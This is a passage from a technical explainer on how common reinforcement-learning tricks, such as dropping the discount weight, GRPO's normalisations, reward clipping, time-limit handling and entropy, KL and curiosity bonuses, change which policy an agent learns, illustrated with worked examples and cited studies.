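If F were the gradient of a function, adding up F along a path would give the change in that function, so the total would be zero for any path that ends where it started. With γ = 0.9 and both probabilities starting at 0.2, raising the first to 0.8 adds 0.108, and then raising the second to 0.8 adds 0.480. Lowering the first back to 0.2 subtracts 0.432, and then lowering the second back to 0.2 subtracts 0.120. The total is 0.036, so F is not the gradient of any function.

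The agent in the example still learns the best policy, which is to choose a₁ in both states, because both components of F are positive. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate values, also uses an update that is generally not a gradient, but Nota and Thomas point out that it still converges under suitable conditions.

The theorem shows only what can happen. In one-step episodes, for example, dropping the weight changes nothing. The theorem also assumes exact Q-values and data from the current policy, and it doesn't cover replayed data, entropy bonuses or natural gradients, which rescale the update. PPO does follow the gradient of an objective while it works on one batch of data, but that objective changes with the next batch.

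### An update that leads to the worst policy

The second example has one parameter, so the agent must choose a₁ with the same probability p in every state. Each episode contains two decisions that matter, and γ is 0.

| | Reward for a₁ | Reward for a₂ | Push towards a₁ under F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First decision | 1 | −1 | 2p(1 − p) |
| Second decision | −2, then 100 | 2, then −100 | −4p(1 − p) |

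The best policy always chooses a₁, for a return of 1 with discounting and 99 without. But F sums to −2p(1 − p), so exact updates drive p towards 0. The discounted return then falls towards −1 and the undiscounted return towards −99, which are the lowest returns any policy can get.

Both correct gradients point in the opposite direction from F. The discounted gradient is 2p(1 − p), because with γ = 0 the outer weight removes the second decision. The undiscounted gradient is 198p(1 − p), because it includes the later rewards of 100 and −100. F gives the second decision full weight but leaves out its later consequences.

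Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar examples exist for values such as 0.99. One such example puts the second decision 100 steps after the first and the final reward 600 steps after that. Always choosing a₁ then returns about 0.36 with discounting and 99 without, while always choosing a₂ returns about −0.36 and −99. F is about −1.5p(1 − p), so the agent again learns to choose a₂, the worst option for an agent that must act the same way everywhere.

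These environments are constructed, and the harm depends on the two decisions sharing a parameter. An agent that could treat them separately would learn a₁ for the first under F. But real agents share parameters between states whenever they use a neural network or cannot tell two situations apart.

### How papers describe the update

Nota and Thomas also examined the papers behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library: A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. All eight algorithms omit the outer weight, and only one of the papers acknowledges this.

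The A3C and ACKTR papers gave expressions that omit the weight and wrongly called them gradients of the expected discounted return. The SAC paper stated that such updates optimise average reward instead and cited Thomas, who had shown this only under a special condition. The survey is small and covers only well-known deep-learning methods. Several of the eight also change the update in other ways, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to every complete algorithm.

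The omission of γᵗ still receives little scrutiny. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, keep γᵗ in their proof but remark that leaving it out is "not harmful". The worst-policy example shows that this is not true in general. They add that their theory also works with γ = 1, but setting γ = 1 removes the discount from Q as well.

### The undiscounted gradient with an error

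Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, offers a defence: F approximates the gradient of the undiscounted return. The average reward at step t equals the average of V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁). Adding this up over an episode shows that the undiscounted return is Σ_s d(s)V(s), with the same weights d as before. By the product rule, its gradient is

Σ_s d(s)∇V(s) + Σ_s V(s)∇d(s).

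The first sum is F, which is why *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) describes the usual update as a "partial gradient" of the undiscounted objective. The second sum is the error, which contains a factor of 1 − γ.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) gives an example of how the update can fall between the gradients of the two objectives. At each step of an endless task, the agent chooses 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Choosing 0 gives a reward of 0. Choosing 1 gives a reward of 0.25 if the previous choice was also 1 and −0.75 if it was 0. For the first step, the previous choice is taken to be 0. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

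Each update raises p when p is above a threshold and lowers it when p is below. The threshold is 0.75 for the discounted gradient, 0.375 for the gradient of the long-run average reward, and 0.5 for the update without the outer weight. An agent that starts at p = 0.6 will therefore learn always to choose 0 with the discounted gradient and always to choose 1 without the weight. Always choosing 1 gives a discounted return of −0.5 and an average reward of 0.25 per step, while always choosing 0 gives 0 for both. A designer who cares about the long run would therefore prefer the update without the weight here, even though it is not the discounted gradient.

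Nota proves that the gradient of the undiscounted return converges to zero if γ rises towards 1 during training. The step sizes must shrink, though not so fast that learning stalls, and 1 − γ must shrink at least in proportion to them. A zero gradient doesn't guarantee the best policy, and the proof doesn't cover the common practice of keeping γ fixed.

With γ fixed, a small 1 − γ doesn't ensure a small error either, because the other factor in the error bound grows with episode length. In the stretched example above, 1 − γ is only 0.01, but the undiscounted gradient is 198p(1 − p) and the update is −1.5p(1 − p).

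### Guarantees when states have separate parameters

Like OffPAC's shortcut, dropping γᵗ changes how much weight each state receives, which again matters less if each state has its own action probabilities. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) prove in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* that such policies reach the optimum of the discounted objective under any state weighting, provided that each state's weights, multiplied by the step sizes, add up to infinity over training. The proof assumes exact values. The correct gradient must meet the same condition, and it too can give too little weight to states the policy rarely visits.

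They concede that the worst-policy example applies once an agent confuses states, but conjecture that neural networks are expressive enough to avoid confusing them.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, calculate how the omission affects speed. They assume separate parameters for each state, a unique best action in each, and the same constant step size for both updates. In the long run, the remaining error without the weight, divided by the error with it, approaches the average over states of

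(state's share with discounting) / (state's share without discounting),

where both shares are those of the optimal policy. Suppose there are two states, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 with discounting and 0.7 and 0.3 without. The ratio is 0.81, so dropping the weight speeds up learning. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 with discounting and 0.9 and 0.1 without, the ratio is 2.33, so dropping it slows learning down.

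For policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues show that, after both are normalised, F and the discounted gradient differ by at most a constant times 1 − γ. The constant again grows with how long episodes can last, so this guarantee is also weak for long episodes.

### What happens when engineers restore the weight

Zhang and colleagues put the γᵗ factor back into PPO and tested it on simulated robots, with 12 combinations of task and discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12, even when they measured the discounted return, although in theory only the version with γᵗ should be expected to maximise that return.

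They suspected that late steps help the network learn useful features, even when those steps hardly affect the objective. To test this, they gave the network a second output. They trained the first output, which controlled the robot, with the correct weights, and the second on the part of the update that those weights remove. Late steps could then affect the robot's behaviour mainly through the layers that the two outputs share. This version beat the corrected PPO in all 8 cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them.

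The advantage depends on late steps resembling early ones. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of all rewards after γᵗ fell below 0.05, ordinary PPO did much worse than the corrected version in 10 of 12 cases. The two-output version did about as well as the corrected one, so it kept much of the benefit of late steps with less of the risk.

### Judging an update that has no objective

Reward shaping can be tested by checking whether the original and altered objectives have the same optimal policies. When the outer weight is dropped, there may be no altered objective to compare. Even if there is one, its existence doesn't show that the update improves the policy. The worst-policy example has a single parameter, and every continuous update in one parameter is the derivative of some function, so that update does maximise an objective, −2p. The update in the two-state example has no objective,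 yet it improves both returns.

Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, likewise treats having an objective and improving the return as separate properties of an update. A small enough step raises the return if the dot product of the update and the original objective's gradient is positive. For both returns, this dot product is positive everywhere in the two-state example and negative everywhere in the worst-policy example.

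Schwab applies this test to a different shortcut, which divides each attempt's contribution by its length. In one example, the agent succeeds in one step 10 per cent of the time, succeeds in 100 steps 80 per cent of the time, and fails after 100 steps 10 per cent of the time. The average update favours the quick success so strongly, partly by making the slow one less likely, that failures become more likely.

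In practice, the test requires estimating both the update and the gradient. Estimating both from the same attempts can give misleading results, because their errors are then correlated. In Schwab's example, doing so gives the wrong sign on average for batches of 2 to 49 attempts, but a formula that combines different attempts is unbiased.

The test also describes only the next small step. In another of Schwab's experiments, the length-normalised update lowered the return at first, but the return later recovered and overtook that of the unnormalised update.

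## Group normalisation in GRPO

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also divides each response's contribution by its length, the shortcut that Schwab examined. These three adjustments affect the objective very differently.

For each prompt, the model writes G responses, and a program gives response i a reward Rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If k responses are right, the average reward is μ = k/G and the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Every token in response i receives the advantage

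Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ.

The update is the average over the group of (Aᵢ/Tᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ), where yᵢ is the response and Tᵢ its length in tokens. (The full algorithm also clips importance ratios and often penalises departures from a reference model. The derivations leave both out.) With eight responses, the advantages are:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
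| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Two popular variants change parts of this procedure. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". DAPO, also from 2025, stands for "Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization".

| Method | Divides by σ | Divides each token's contribution by | All-right or all-wrong groups |
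| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | Yes | The length of its response | Keeps them |
| Dr. GRPO | No | A constant | Keeps them |
| DAPO | Yes | The total length of the group | Replaces them |

### Subtracting the group mean

Let bᵢ be the average reward of the other G − 1 responses. The group's total reward is Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, and dividing this by G gives μ. Therefore

Rᵢ − μ = (G − 1)/G × (Rᵢ − bᵢ).

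The model writes its responses independently, so bᵢ contains no information about response i. On average, subtracting it changes the update by bᵢ times the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero:

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Without the two divisions, the average update is exactly (G − 1)/G times the average of R ∇log π(y), and that average is the true gradient of the success rate p. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) also point this out in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. A slightly larger learning rate makes up for the factor of (G − 1)/G.

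The factor is harmless only if every prompt gets the same number of responses. If a designer sampled 4 responses for easy prompts and 16 for hard ones, the factors would be 3/4 and 15/16, and hard prompts would count 25 per cent more than easy ones. Using bᵢ as the baseline instead of μ avoids this.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

In a large group, μ is close to p and σ is close to √(p(1 − p)). Leaving length aside, the average update for a prompt is then

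∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is

2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)),

so by the chain rule the update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Over many prompts, GRPO climbs the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give this derivation, along with an exact formula for groups of any size.

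The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement in the success rate. It is lowest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues call this a "question-level difficulty bias". The exact formula gives a milder effect for realistic groups:

| Success rate | Weight without division, G = 8 | Weight in GRPO, G = 8 | Weight in GRPO, very large groups |
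| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.88 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.88 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.88 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

With eight responses, the weight never exceeds √7, or about 2.65. With two or three responses, dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the objective by a constant, because every group with both right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation.

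A large weight doesn't mean that very hard prompts dominate training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that one group's update, without length normalisation, is exactly

σ × (average ∇log π of the right answers − average ∇log π of the wrong answers).

Without the division by σ, the factor is σ² instead of σ. If the bracket has the same size for both groups, a group with one right answer in eight contributes 66 per cent as much to the update as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44 per cent as much without the division. The evenly split group still contributes the most under GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

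Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to put success rates on a scale where sampling noise is about the same everywhere, and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) also draws this connection. Uniform noise makes the scale convenient for measurement, but it is not a reason to value an improvement from 94 to 95 per cent more than one from 50 to 51. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to the plain success rate.

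### When the optimum survives

For a single prompt, 2 arcsin √p increases with p, so dividing by σ doesn't change how policies rank. For several prompts, dividing by σ preserves the optimum if one policy can solve all of them every time. That policy gets the highest possible score on every prompt under both objectives, and any policy that sometimes fails scores lower under both. Davis and Recht make this point for sufficiently expressive models.

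The optimum can change if doing better on one prompt means doing worse on another. Suppose a model can answer in two styles. Style A solves the first prompt 50 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. Style B solves them 38 and 100 per cent of the time. A has the higher mean success rate, 70 per cent compared with 69, but B has the higher arcsine score, 2.24 compared with 2.03.

Training would also move in the wrong direction. Suppose it can adjust only the share of responses written in style B. Moving from pure A to pure B steadily lowers the first success rate by a total of 0.12 and raises the second by 0.10, so the true gradient always points towards A. At pure A, the arcsine weights change the gradient to −0.12 × 2 + 0.10 × 3.33 = +0.09, which points towards B. It stays positive all the way to pure B, so GRPO with very large groups replaces the better style with the worse one.

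The exact formula shows that the preferred style depends on the group size. The table shows how much B gains and loses relative to A.

| What training climbs | B's gain on the second prompt | B's loss on the first prompt | Preferred style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 0.10 | 0.12 | A |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.17 | 0.19 | A |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.25 | 0.22 | B |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.64 | 0.24 | B |

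Designers usually choose G by trading off noise against compute. Gong and colleagues, for instance, choose it to minimise the error of the estimated gradient for a fixed total number of responses. They can treat G this way because their method doesn't divide by σ, which would make the objective depend on G.

In this example, GRPO sacrifices accuracy on a harder prompt to perfect an easy one, so the division cannot be described simply as extra help for hard prompts. Rejection sampling, which trains only on right answers, favours hard prompts by contrast. Davis and Recht show that it approximately performs gradient ascent on log p, and A scores higher on that measure, averaging −0.40 compared with −0.48.

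Prompts plausibly compete in language models because they all share the same parameters. Even with a single prompt, a penalty for moving away from a reference model can have a similar effect, because rescaling the reward for success changes its weight relative to the penalty and can therefore change which policy is best.

### How much weight moves in practice

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. They calculated what share of the total update would come from problems of each difficulty if each problem had its own single parameter.

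| Share of the total update | Without division | GRPO, very large groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Success rate from 0.4 to 0.6 | 22.8% | 17.5% |

These figures come from the large-group formula, not from training a language model. In a simulation with groups of eight, a common size, the share for extreme problems was 17.0 per cent with the division and 14.3 per cent without it. This shift is much smaller than the one the formula gives for large groups.

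The simulation had 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single parameter that set its success rate. Their starting difficulties were drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may be due to step size. Since σ is at most 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the designer lowers the learning rate.

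Each prompt in this simulation also has its own parameter, so the model never has to give up success on one prompt to gain it on another. Without that trade-off, both methods have the same optimum, and the experiment compares how fast they approach it. It can't show what happens when the trade-off exists.

### Discarding unanimous groups

The model learns nothing from a group whose responses are all right or all wrong. If each response is right with probability p, a group of G responses has probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ of being all right or all wrong. On Big-Math, the formula predicts that this happens in 44 per cent of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick found 43 per cent when they drew groups from the recorded attempts. For groups of 64, the predicted share is still 17 per cent.

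DAPO replaces unanimous groups with groups for other prompts until the batch is full. If a share m of all groups is mixed, leaving out the unanimous ones removes only zeros from the average, so the expected update is 1/m times as large but points in the same direction. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, prove that this filtering only rescales GRPO's objective. They also show that choosing prompts by their estimated success rate, as many other methods do, changes the objective itself.

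In experiments by Okonkwo and colleagues, filtering raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 34.8 to 36.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 44.1 to 45.7 per cent for the 7B model. It needed 2.9 and 2.4 times as many responses, respectively, for the same number of updates, because the model still has to generate the responses that filtering discards.

The proof assumes that the replacement is a fresh draw from all prompts. If the program keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, the weight for that prompt is divided by the probability that it produces a mixed group. With G = 8, the weight at a 1 per cent success rate then rises from 2.6 to 34, while the weight at 50 per cent barely changes. The DAPO version in Bay and Yearick's simulation appears to work this way. It improved the hardest prompts fastest, but that result is weak evidence about filters that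 draw new prompts.

### Dividing by response length

With the length division but without σ, the average update in a large group is the average of

((R − p)/T) ∇log π(y).

The proof for the group mean no longer works, because the update multiplies the baseline p by 1/T, which depends on the response. At p = 0.5, a right answer effectively receives a reward of 0.0005 if it has 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 if it has 10,000. A wrong answer receives −0.0005 or −0.00005 at the same lengths. The update therefore favours shorter responses among right answers and longer ones among wrong answers.

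The update still leaves a policy that always answers correctly unchanged, because all its advantages are zero. But before training reaches such a policy, the update can push the model towards long wrong answers, as it does in Schwab's example.

Liu and colleagues proposed this as a partial explanation for why responses grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Many people had taken the growth as a sign of more sophisticated reasoning. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, rewards and response lengths rose together under both methods. When the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept growing, but Dr. GRPO's did not. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its accuracy was similar.

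Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Liu and colleagues also found the length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute the explanation because a longer response also has more terms in the sum that GRPO divides by T, so the loss doesn't simply shrink with length. They argue instead that a negative advantage makes every token of a wrong answer less likely, including the token that ends it, so the model tends to write more.

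The two mechanisms can operate together. The objection is correct about the size of the loss, but dividing by T still gives a long response less weight than the true gradient does. The end-of-response effect exists with or without the division. It doesn't guarantee longer responses, because training on right answers in the same group makes their end tokens more likely. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone, which fits both explanations.

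The effect of dividing by length depends on the task. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is larger in GSPO than in GRPO, where it is minor because right and wrong answers contribute about equally. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model whose responses list the objects in an image. Early in training, short responses were more likely to receive positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed the model to report fewer objects. Dividing by a constant removed this bias.

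The spread of response lengths also matters. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that GRPO's length division made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where wrong answers became much longer than right ones, while training was stable on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For a given prompt, the standard deviation of response lengths was 110 per cent of their mean on the first model and 45 per cent on the second.

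DAPO addresses this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. All responses to a prompt then share the same divisor, but prompts with long responses count less than they would under Dr. GRPO's constant divisor.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) criticises DAPO's rule because long responses contribute more tokens, so the balance between right and wrong answers depends on their lengths. The true gradient of the original objective has the same dependence, because the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens. By the standard of that objective, then, the dependence is not a bias. The departure from the true gradient comes from the group-dependent divisor.

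The paper's experiments do not clearly favour either GRPO's divisor or DAPO's. Across four combinations of model and training data, DAPO's rule had the higher peak accuracy in three, but GRPO's had the higher accuracy at the final step in three. The paper's own rule, which averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, had the highest final accuracy in three of the four. It may be a useful stabiliser, but it moves the update further from the true gradient.

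### An ablation on a small model

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) changed GRPO's divisions separately. Hou trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems for 80 steps, with groups of eight and two random seeds per variant. One variant divided by a constant instead of the length, and Dr. GRPO also dropped the division by σ. Another made both changes and also stopped subtracting the mean, and the last divided by the group mean instead of σ.

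Dr. GRPO reached a final accuracy of 52.9 per cent with one seed and 54.4 per cent with another, while a single run of standard GRPO reached 52.6 per cent. Dr. GRPO's leads of 0.3 and 1.8 points are no larger than the differences between seeds of the same variant, which ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that Dr. GRPO is better.

The variants' two-seed averages ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 per cent, a spread more than twice the largest difference between seeds. Some of the variants may really differ, but two seeds are too few to tell. Hou's description of them all as lying within seed noise is therefore too strong.

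The setting would also hide most of the effects the theory predicts. With groups of eight, GRPO's weight varies only between 1.86 and 2.65. Responses in Hou's standard run averaged between 106 and 136 tokens, so the very long wrong answers that dividing by length favours were probably rare.

The choice of prompt mattered far more. With instructions but no worked examples, the model solved 0.08 per cent of problems, so about 99.4 per cent of groups would contain only wrong answers. Adding three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3 per cent, so about 80 per cent of groups would contain both right and wrong answers.

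## Clipped rewards, bonuses and penalties

GRPO normalises rewards after comparing them within a group. Other tricks change each reward before any comparison, add a term to it, or change when the algorithm stops counting rewards. Most can change which policy is best, and a very small example is usually enough to show how.

### Clipping

DQN, an agent that learned to play a varied set of Atari games in 2015, replaced every reward r with

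max(−1, min(1, r)).

Scores differ enormously between games, and clipping made it easier to find one step size that worked for all of them. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, which can earn 1,600 points that DQN clipped to 1. The agent therefore maximises how often it scores instead of how much.

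Clipping changes nothing if all rewards already lie between −1 and 1, as in Pong. If every reward is −c, 0 or c for some c of at least 1, clipping only divides the rewards by c, which doesn't affect which policies are best. Otherwise, clipping can change which action is best, even in a single choice. Suppose action A gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while action B always gives 5. A's average reward is 10, but after clipping it is 0.1 and B's is 1.

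van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a repair called Pop-Art, which keeps the original rewards and rescales what the network has to predict. It tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training targets. The network predicts (target − μ)/σ, and the program converts this output back into a value.

Updating μ and σ would by itself change every converted value. Suppose μ is 20, σ is 10 and the output for some state is 2, so its value is 40. If large new targets raise μ to 100 and σ to 50, the same output would mean 200. Pop-Art therefore also adjusts the weights w and offset b of the network's last layer:

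w_new = (σ/σ_new) w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

The output becomes −1.2, and the value is still −1.2 × 50 + 100 = 40. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that this adjustment preserves the network's values for every input. They also prove a limit on the absolute size of the normalised targets. If each new target moves the statistics by a fraction of 0.0001, the limit is 100, whatever the rewards are.

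Later Atari agents, including Agent57, mostly used a different method, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They learn h(Q) instead of Q, where h compresses large values. An increasing h preserves the ranking of actions when outcomes are certain, but averaging the compressed values can change the ranking when outcomes are random. The table applies each method to the choice between A and B, using h(x) = √(x + 1) − 1 and converting the compressed results back to the original scale.

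| Method | Learned value of A | Learned value of B | Preferred action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards | 10 | 5 | A |
| Clipped rewards | 0.1 | 1 | B |
| Original rewards, clipped errors | 0.11 | 5 | B |
| Compressed values | 2.63 | 5 | B |
| Pop-Art | 10 | 5 | A |

The third row applies to DQN, which also clipped its temporal-difference errors to [−1, 1]. With clipped errors, the estimate for A settles where 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × V, so removing only the reward clipping would not have restored the right choice.

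In practice, clipping often works well on Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many of these games. In the paper's comparison, clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the other methods.

Pop-Art's results depend on the setting. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games. With Pop-Art, the agent's median score was 110 per cent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 per cent with unclipped rewards. The baseline, IMPALA, scored about 60 per cent with clipping and almost 0 without it. However, using a separate scale for each game can also change how much each game influences the shared parameters, much as GRPO's division by σ changes the influence of each prompt.

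*Observe and Look Further* (2018) tried Pop-Art in an agent whose training data contained highly rewarding states from the start, where it did significantly worse than the compression method. The paper suggests that some updates damaged the network before the statistics had adapted. The proof doesn't exclude this, because a normalised target of 100 can still cause a very large update.

### Treating a time limit as an ending

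Designers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps, such as 1,000. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish limits that are part of the task, as in a timed race, from limits that only give the agent more varied experience of a task that has no limit.

Value learning normally moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′), or towards r alone if the task has ended. A common mistake is to use r alone whenever an episode reaches a time limit, even if the task would have continued.

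Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.15 per step, or leave for a single reward of 1, which ends the task. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 1.5, so the agent should stay. But suppose the designer cuts off each episode after 10 steps and treats the cutoff as the end of the task. For an agent that always stays, one "stay" in ten then appears to end the task. If the agent would leave on the next step for a reward of 1, that reward is multiplied by 0.9 for discounting and by 0.9 for the apparent chance that the task continues. The estimated value of staying is therefore 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.96, so leaving now looks better.

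Once the agent leaves immediately, it rarely reaches the time limit. The estimate for staying then rises towards 1.5 again, and the agent may go back to staying. Pardo and colleagues identify the estimate's dependence on the agent's behaviour as a source of unstable training.

Their repair is to use r + γV(s′) at time limits as well. It rests on the fact that a return splits exactly into the rewards before time T and the value of the state at T:

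V(sₜ) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹r_{T−1} + γᵀ⁻ᵗV(s_T)].

The true values therefore satisfy the corrected update wherever the designer puts the limit. In the example, staying has a value of 1.5 again. The mistake is harmless only when it doesn't change the ranking of actions, for example when the agent could get no reward after the limit.

The repair also affects potential-based shaping. The earlier advice to set the potential to zero when a time limit stops an attempt is right if the limit is a true ending. If the algorithm instead adds γV(s′) at the limit, s′ should keep its ordinary potential, because its shaped value already contains −Φ(s′), which cancels the leftover term.

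When the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of the paper's examples, waiting earns nothing and jumping earns 1, but after jumping the agent loses 1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to jump on the last step. In episodes of three or more steps, an agent that doesn't know how much time is left does best by never jumping.

A grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, shows how much the treatment of the limit matters. Each move costs 1 and episodes last three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three Q-learning agents on it:

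- The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even if it could not get there in time.
- An agent that knew the remaining time stayed put when both goals were out of reach.
- An agent with the corrected update headed for the more valuable goal.

The second agent is optimal for the three-step task and the third for the unlimited task, but the standard agent is optimal for neither.

The corrected update also worked on a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. An agent given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode. This gains distance in a timed task but would cause a fall if the episode continued. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant gains from the corrected update, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, two robots that reach the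 time limit more easily.

### Entropy and KL terms

When the agent gets a bonus for random choices, called an entropy bonus, the objective becomes

E[Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)))],

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a) log π(a), and α is the weight of the bonus. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is a "soft" value that includes the future entropy bonuses. If a single choice offers rewards of 1 and 0 and α is 1, the best policy takes the better action only 73 per cent of the time.

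In a single choice, the best action is still the most likely one. Over several steps, the entropy bonus can make a worse action more likely, because it raises the value of states with many options. Suppose action X earns 1 and ends the episode. Action Y leads to a state with four actions, each of which earns 0.5 and ends the episode. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. The soft value of Y is 0.5 + 0.5 × log 4 = 1.19, compared with 1 for X, so the agent is more likely to choose Y, although X earns twice as much.

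Doubling every reward reverses this preference. X is now worth 2 and Y is worth 1 + 0.69 = 1.69, so the probability of X rises from 40 to 65 per cent. Multiplying the rewards by a constant has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by the same constant.

Skalse and colleagues determine exactly which changes are safe in a given environment. Two reward functions have the same soft optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and average-preserving redistribution of reward among next states. Shaping survives because Φ(s′) comes out of the soft maximum unchanged:

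α log Σ exp((Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))/α) = α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α) − Φ(s′).

For example, if the state after Y gets a potential of 0.7, moving there adds 0.7 to the reward and each action from there subtracts 0.7, so the probability of X remains 40 per cent.

The result also excludes changes that are harmless without the bonus, such as the extra penalty for retreating from s₁ in the three-state example. A soft policy still retreats sometimes, and the penalty makes it retreat less often.

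Designers can recover the original optimum by reducing α to zero during training. The soft optimal policy can fall short of the best original return by at most

α log(number of actions)/(1 − γ),

because the total entropy bonus can't exceed this amount and is never negative. The bound says nothing about whether the algorithm finds the optimum at each stage, and reducing α too early can end exploration before the agent has found good actions.

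Language-model training often has a similar term, which penalises departures from a reference model. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's responses y. The optimal policy is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/α).

With rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal policy's odds of success are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/α). If the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time and α is 0.5, the optimal policy is right only 45 per cent of the time. Doubling the reward raises this to 86 per cent. If the reference model always succeeds on a prompt, the penalty does not change the optimum for that prompt, because copying the reference model is best with or without it.

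A designer may want the KL term for its own sake, for instance to keep the model's language readable. The term is then part of the original objective, so the designer has no reason to want a policy that would be optimal without it.

### Curiosity and milestone bonuses

When rewards are rare, designers often give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to predict the output of another, whose random weights are fixed. The bonus is the prediction error, which is high in new states and falls as the agent revisits them.

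If the bonus falls to zero everywhere, the agent ends up with the original objective, but some states never become predictable, so their bonus persists. Suppose leaving a room earns a reward of 1, while a television in the room shows endless new noise that earns a bonus of 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.9, watching forever is worth 2, so the agent does best to stay. Forbes and colleagues describe a real example in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with extremely sparse rewards, where agents trained with RND actively seek danger, a behavior researchers call "dancing with skulls".

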